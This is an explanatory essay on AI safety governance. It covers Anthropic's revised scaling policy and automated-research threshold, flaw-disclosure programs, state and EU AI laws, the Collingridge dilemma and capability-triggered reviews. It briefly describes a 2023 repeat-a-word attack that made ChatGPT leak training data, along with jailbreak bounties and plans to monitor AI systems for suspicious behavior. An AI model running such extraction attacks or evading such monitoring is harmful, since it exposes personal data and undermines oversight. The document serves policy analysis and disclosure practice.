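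Williams and Freund, who research AI policy, started with a negative view but ended with a more favorable one. They would rather a company admit its limits than retain a commitment it won't follow. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and added two new documents. A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists nonbinding safety goals on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and skip the reports.

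Little besides reputation had held the pledge in place, since no other company's products depended on it and Anthropic needed nobody's consent to remove it. On 18 November 2026 critics tried to increase the damage to Anthropic's reputation with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers charge that the company "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" while racing to build self-improving AI. "Weakened" is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. Over 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. Investors were evidently not put off, because the day after the statement appeared Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, a record, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*.

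### A threshold met by expectation

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it can be met in two ways. A model could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or Anthropic could "observe or expect" its models to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. In the second case, the automation of research must plausibly account for much of the speedup.

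In a filing for its share sale on 2 November 2026, Anthropic warned that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second the pace of the whole company. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement of the declaration, so the charge that the company acted quietly is stronger here.

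Letting expectations count makes sense because test results show how fast research was moving some months ago, so a company that waited for proof would always act late. But outsiders have trouble checking a forecast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the line by 15 July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just short of 2. METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the same day as the review. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from that study that Anthropic had crossed the line. The published study omits most of the evidence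 its evaluators had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

Crossing the threshold now commits Anthropic to pursue goals from its roadmap, but does not require it to stop. The goals include keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. The old policy set a similar threshold, and Karnofsky writes that people generally understood it to require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, which Anthropic could not do in time without something like a pause. Without the February revision, Anthropic would have had to choose less than nine months later between stopping and breaking its own rule, though the clause on competitors might have exempted it.

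Anthropic has since restrained itself in other ways. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development and gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Other major developers backed the call, though doing so commits them to very little (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and announced the pause in general releases. The pause covers only releases because Amodei still considers a halt to development infeasible and undesirable.

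Mowshowitz promised in April to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. The pause Anthropic began on 30 November is too recent to show whether it meets those conditions. If it lasts, it will suggest that a company can hold back without having committed to do so in advance, though Anthropic could still reverse the decision as easily as it made it.

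### Reporting flaws in models

People who find flaws in AI models have had to improvise when deciding whom to tell and when to publish, while those who find flaws in ordinary software can draw on decades of practice. In 2023, researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output pieces of its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, a waiting period they borrowed from software security.

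*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a more regular system with three parts. The first is a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for the people who look for them. The second is company disclosure programs that cover many kinds of flaw and give researchers a *safe harbor*, a promise not to punish testing done in good faith. Researchers need this promise because getting around a model's safeguards usually breaks the company's terms of use, even when they do it to report the weakness. The third is a shared system for passing reports along. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, often works on several companies' models, so telling one company leaves the users of the others exposed.

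Companies have adopted parts of the second proposal. OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty paid for ordinary security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. In 2024, Anthropic began paying invited researchers for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics, and in 2025 OpenAI offered rewards for similar jailbreaks in biology. But the companies still decide which flaws count. Like many software bounties, OpenAI's biology program also removed the threat of publication by requiring participants to sign a confidentiality agreement.

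Governments have separately created duties to report incidents. California requires a developer to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Under the European Union's code of practice, the deadline ranges from two to 15 days depending on the harm. These duties fall on developers and mostly begin once something serious has happened. Under them, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that has hurt nobody has no duty to report it and gets no protection.

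Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, examined ten state bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten contains a safe harbor for good-faith research done with the help of a frontier model. Disclose.io infers that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate testers, though developers were already refusing such requests before the laws existed. Connecticut's law partly addresses this by defining a cyberattack as access without authorization, which excludes tests that the system's owner has approved.

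### What the laws fix and what they leave open

Four AI laws draw on the companies' own frameworks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| Feature of company frameworks | What the laws do with it |
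|---|---|
| A written, published framework | The states require it; in the EU it goes to the regulator, with a public summary where needed |
| Capability thresholds | Developers must have them but choose their own |
| Safeguards at each threshold | Developers choose and describe them |
| A promise to stop | Absent from California's law; present in the EU code, on the developer's own criteria |
| Outside review | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028; the EU code requires outside testing, with exceptions |
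| The right to revise the framework | Developers keep it; California requires them to publish their reasons |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million. This turns a voluntary policy into a legal duty, but the developer can still change the text. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, after the law took effect, and the law did not prevent the revision. In any case, the company had written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the legal requirements, so it could reduce the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing its legal obligations.

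The laws keep some risks in scope even when a company's policy drops them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer mentions radiological and nuclear risks or cyber operations. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of them, so the company must still address them in its compliance framework. However, the definition covers only events that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

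Legislators have tried to write a stop rule into law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. The closest surviving equivalent is a European code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign, so in Europe it still makes a version of the promise it dropped at home. Each company writes its own test of what is acceptable, but the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

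Illinois has gone furthest in checking whether companies follow their own written frameworks. Its annual independent audits will be the first required by any American state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can catch a developer that ignores its framework, but has less to check if the framework requires little.

International agreements are even looser. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris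 Call also lacks the promise in the 2024 Seoul commitments not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below set thresholds.

Codification has therefore fixed the form of the frameworks but left most of the numbers and safeguards to the companies. It also made it law that each developer writes its own framework. This may be the hardest part to change, because a legislature that wanted common thresholds would have to take that authority away from companies that have organized their compliance around it. Under California's law, from January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including which models and developers it covers, but only the legislature can adopt the changes.

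## Whether to set AI safety norms early or late

AI developers wrote their first safety frameworks before anyone had built the models their strictest rules covered, and within three years Anthropic had dropped the central promise of its framework as unworkable. Waiting might have produced a better promise, but it would have given companies more time to get used to working without one. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

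### The Collingridge dilemma

People can prevent a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that one of these conditions is usually missing. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's main example, the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the effects of leaded fuel. By 1980 the effects were obvious, but so much else depended on cars that changing them was slow and expensive. Collingridge called this *entrenchment*, which is close to what economists call lock-in.

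Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called *corrigible*, because he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and easily, and if the mistake does only minor damage that they can soon repair. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe his other advice, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding huge projects that take years to build. He also warned about the *hedging circle*. Energy planners who fear a shortage build enough power plants to meet a high forecast of demand, consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and the forecast then appears correct.

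Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that people who can't predict a technology's effects can't tell how much corrigibility is worth paying for. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Some mistakes are also too small or rare to justify the expense, and a less flexible plan may be better when time is short. Collingridge was right that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing what will happen to it, but one can't judge whether that flexibility is worth the expense. Croy proposes more modestly that, because some effects are easier to predict than others (those of electric cars were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of cars in 1908), developers should make sure that some of the options they pursue are corrigible, without requiring it of all of them.

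The dilemma may also be less severe than Collingridge thought. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks fairly well. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways, as when a new engine emits a known pollutant. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyze, but a small number of competent operators run them with several layers of protection. Parson places AI among the more difficult technologies, which are so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities. A rule for "AI" can easily cover too much or too little, and developers may evade it with small changes.

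### A two-period example

Suppose a community can set a norm now or wait one period. A norm set now has probability q of being wrong, in which case the community suffers a loss R from revising it and from any harm it does in the meantime. Waiting reveals which norm is right, but it brings a loss H from harm during the wait and a loss E because established practices become harder to change. The expected loss is qR from setting the norm now and H + E from waiting, so the community should act now if qR is less than H + E.

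The table assumes that q is 0.5 and H is 2.

| Situation | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to revise: R = 2, E = 3 | 1 | 5 | Act now |
| Hard to revise: R = 20, E = 3 | 10 | 5 | Wait |
| Hard to revise, and practice hardens more: R = 20, E = 9 | 10 | 11 | Act now |
| Hard to revise, and waiting leaves a 30% chance of error: R = 20, E = 3 | 10 | 11 | Act now |

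Whatever raises R often raises E too, so the second row alone is not enough reason for communities to put off norms that would be hard to revise. A norm is hard to revise when many people have built equipment, contracts and training around it, and without the norm, they will build these things around whatever they do instead. Early network operators, for example, built the internet around trust, which made checks much harder to add later. In the third row, E rises enough to make acting now the better choice again. If E rises at least half as fast as R in this example, a higher R never strengthens the case for waiting.

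The fourth row covers the case where waiting does not settle the doubt. If the norm still has a 30 percent chance of being wrong after the wait, the community loses 5 by waiting and then expects to lose another 6 to revision. AI may well be like this, since even Anthropic's own tests left the biological risk from its models unclear.

Setting norms early can also prevent people from learning. AI Impacts found that opponents of geoengineering had blocked even small experiments, partly on the grounds that nobody had shown the technology to be safe. A mistaken norm may last a long time if it forbids the research needed to test it, which raises R.

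Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental policy. Pindyck (2009), in *Optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, also uses a two-period model, in which it may be impossible to reverse environmental damage or recover the money spent to prevent it. Pommeret and Prieur explain in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* that irreversible spending favors a later policy, while irreversible damage favors an earlier one. In the example above, irreversible spending raises R and irreversible damage raises H.

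Croy's objection applies here too, because nobody can put reliable numbers on q, R, H and E for AI. But it is often possible to identify who would have to agree to a revision, and that is enough to rank norms roughly by R.

### AI norms sorted by the cost of reversing them

| Norm | Cost of revising it | Cost of starting late | What the test favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds | Low, if one body can change them | Low to moderate | Set now and expect to adjust |
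| Duties to report incidents | Fairly low | Moderate, because early incidents go unrecorded | Set now |
| Who may audit developers or amend the rules | High | High | Set early, for a limited term |
| Rules against acts that nobody can undo, such as releasing dangerous weights | Low | Very high | Hold back first |

Anthropic doubled the interval between its tests without needing anyone's consent, so a poor first choice was easy to correct. The same interval would be much harder to change if a legislature wrote it into a statute.

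Reporting duties are worth setting early because they produce evidence that lowers the chance of error in other norms, and an agency can't recover a record of incidents that nobody wrote down. If a duty is too broad, the agency will receive many trivial reports, but it can narrow the duty later.

The authority to audit or amend is the clearest case of R and E rising together. Whoever holds it will resist giving it up, whether lawmakers gave it to the wrong body or waited and let developers keep it by default. Lawmakers can reduce R by granting the authority for a few years at a time, so that keeping the arrangement requires a new decision.

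Developers can later drop a rule against publishing model weights, but they can't recall weights they have already published. This favors withholding a model until someone has tested what people could do with it. Researchers and small companies lose the use of the model in the meantime, and withholding it achieves little if others have already published weights that are just as dangerous. Vermeer warns policymakers not to rely heavily on controlling weights or software, because US export controls failed to stop the spread of encryption programs. The timing test therefore supports withholding weights only if enough developers do so.

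### Four views on timing

Some people want to settle norms while there are still only a few important developers. AI Impacts found that researchers have particular influence over a technology early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Parson's account of nuclear power and aviation also suggests that a few competent operators are easier to control than many. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, argues from experience at TikTok and elsewhere that adding safety after launch is far more expensive and less effective than designing it in from the start, though she gives no figures.

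AI Impacts itself doubts that a taboo would work for AI, because so many people have already built careers in the field. That is a good objection to stopping AI research altogether, but a weaker one to rules for the most expensive models, which only a few companies can train. Early rules can also last a long time without covering enough. *We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, describes how a US judge rejected lie detector evidence at a murder trial in 1922, in a decision that led to a general standard for scientific evidence. Courts have mostly kept such evidence out of criminal trials since then. But the standard applied only in court, and by 1983 American employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million lie detector tests a year. Rules for today's leading AI developers could similarly fail to cover AI elsewhere.

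The case for waiting is that norms need evidence and agreement first. Vermeer doesn't recommend waiting on every norm, but he expects a moratorium on AI research to fail unless people first agree on the risks. He notes that many who signed the 2023 pause letter ignored it themselves. Vykhrest wants safety measures early, but she also gives an example of the danger of haste. Legislators passed Germany's law on illegal online speech in response to a crisis, and she considers it too blunt.

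But waiting for agreement can mean waiting for an accident. Vermeer suggests that an incident that made the public aware of catastrophic risk might create the missing consensus. By then the community would have suffered the accident, and it would probably write blunt rules in a hurry. Waiting is therefore more reasonable for a general moratorium, which needs wide support to work, than for a reporting duty that could provide the evidence.

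Others want provisional rules with mandatory reviews. Aidinoff and Kaiser call for regular reviews by specialists and members of affected communities. Parson wants authorities to adopt controls early, despite uncertainty, and to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them later. He accepts that this would move some power from elected bodies to technical experts.

Reviewers may revise the easy parts of a rule and leave the rest, as NIH did with its guidelines. The US rules on research with human subjects grew out of reforms in the 1970s. The government updated them as recently as 2017, but Aidinoff and Kaiser find that they still fit poorly with projects that analyze huge sets of personal data bought from other companies. Developers under commercial pressure may also use a review to weaken a rule. The review clause should therefore require reviewers to consider the rule's scope as well as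 its numbers, and should state what happens if they don't finish. Opponents of the rule can gain from delaying the review if the rule then lapses, and supporters can gain if it stays in force.

A fourth group distrusts early rules written by the people they bind. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that "self-policing is not enough". In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, but some refused and he could not compel them. The attempt also backfired, because Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission had become scarce, concluded that their suspicions were correct, and pressed their government harder to take the subject seriously. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, by contrast, residents added a permanent biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections to NIH's requirements. These stricter rules evidently did not drive away the biotechnology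 industry, since the city later became one of its centers.

Collingridge also distrusted experts who judge technologies they are committed to. Genus and Stirling describe what he called the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe had dominated the field, so few others could correct the error. But Collingridge never explained how to choose the outsiders who should have a say, or how to give them real influence.

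Rules written by the people they bind can be useful first drafts, because outsiders often have nothing else to start from. The Cambridge residents started from NIH's guidelines, and AI legislators have started from company frameworks. Such rules become much more dangerous if the people they bind also keep the sole right to amend them.

### How far AI resembles the older technologies

Vermeer compared four technologies on features that affect how governments and industry can govern them.

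| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering, about 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer then matched these earlier technologies to three possible futures for AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can track, an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might suit it. If AI poses little risk, industry could govern it through shared standards, as engineers did with the internet. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, he preferred partnerships between governments and researchers, as in genetic engineering, to the aggressive controls that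 failed for encryption.

A single AI model can move from one of these futures to another. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of specialized hardware, but copying its weights takes almost none. Controls modeled on those for nuclear technology might therefore work until the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

The older cases also involved more agreement about risk. The biologists of 1975 broadly agreed that recombinant DNA posed meaningful risks and limited their discussion to technical safety questions. When researchers later learned to edit the genes of human embryos, the ethical questions were harder, more people had a stake, and leading scientists disagreed about whether to call for a moratorium. AI is more like embryo editing in this respect. Agreement may have grown since Vermeer wrote in 2024, though major developers have only backed a loose call for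 slower progress.

AI development is concentrated in a few companies, which should make it easier to control, but those companies are competing intensely. Collingridge thought competition made technologies harder to control, because rivals focus on improving the same design and stop considering alternatives. In the older cases, gatekeepers such as NIH and the medical journals usually didn't compete with the people they governed, but an AI developer that adopts a burdensome norm has to persuade its competitors to follow.

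Restraint is still possible under competition. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists many technologies that governments abandoned or never built, and notes that states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered. He warns that people easily overlook such cases because unbuilt weapons leave little trace. But he finds that several conditions that made restraint easier are weaker or missing for AI, including a long development path with no profitable products along the way and a single institution in charge.

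Communities have often corrected norms after something went wrong, but AI may offer fewer chances to do that. AI Impacts points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, H in the example could be far larger than in any of the older cases, and it would be unacceptable to wait for a failure to show which norms are wrong.

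### Reviews set by date or by capability

AI also changes faster than the older technologies did. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. At that rate, it would grow about 10-fold between yearly reviews and more than 300-fold over the two and a half years in which NIH's first guidelines stayed practically unchanged.

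Even specialists have trouble keeping up with AI progress. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured could do tasks of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. By November, the best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

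One response is to start a review when measured capability has risen by a set amount. If a norm were reviewed whenever the time horizon quadrupled, reviews would come about every seven months at the current pace. If progress slowed to half that pace, they would come about every fourteen months, without anyone having to predict the slowdown.

Such a trigger depends on the quality of the measurement behind it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has units that each represent the same amount of improvement. A tenfold rise in time horizon therefore doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous. Time horizons may also miss important abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still lag on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,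 its staff found none of the results useful. A review trigger can still work with an imperfect scale because it decides only when people should look at a norm again. Deciding whether a model is safe would require a much better measure.

The estimates are also noisy. For the model that reached about 12 hours, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of doubling, that range spans about 13 months of progress, so a trigger based on one estimate could be off by more than half a year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

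This favors a trigger based on growth since the last review over one set at a fixed number of hours. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the measured growth is still correct. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR recruited more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would make the error differ between old and new models.

A developer that wants to avoid a review could also delay or withhold the measurements that would trigger it. Outside evaluators can test public models freely, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased ones and for permission to publish what they find, as METR did at Anthropic. A capability trigger therefore needs a backup date. For example, reviewers could begin when outside tests show a quadrupling, or after eight months if none has been shown. They could adjust numerical thresholds at every review but less often reconsider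 who may audit or amend the rules, since those changes take longer to negotiate.
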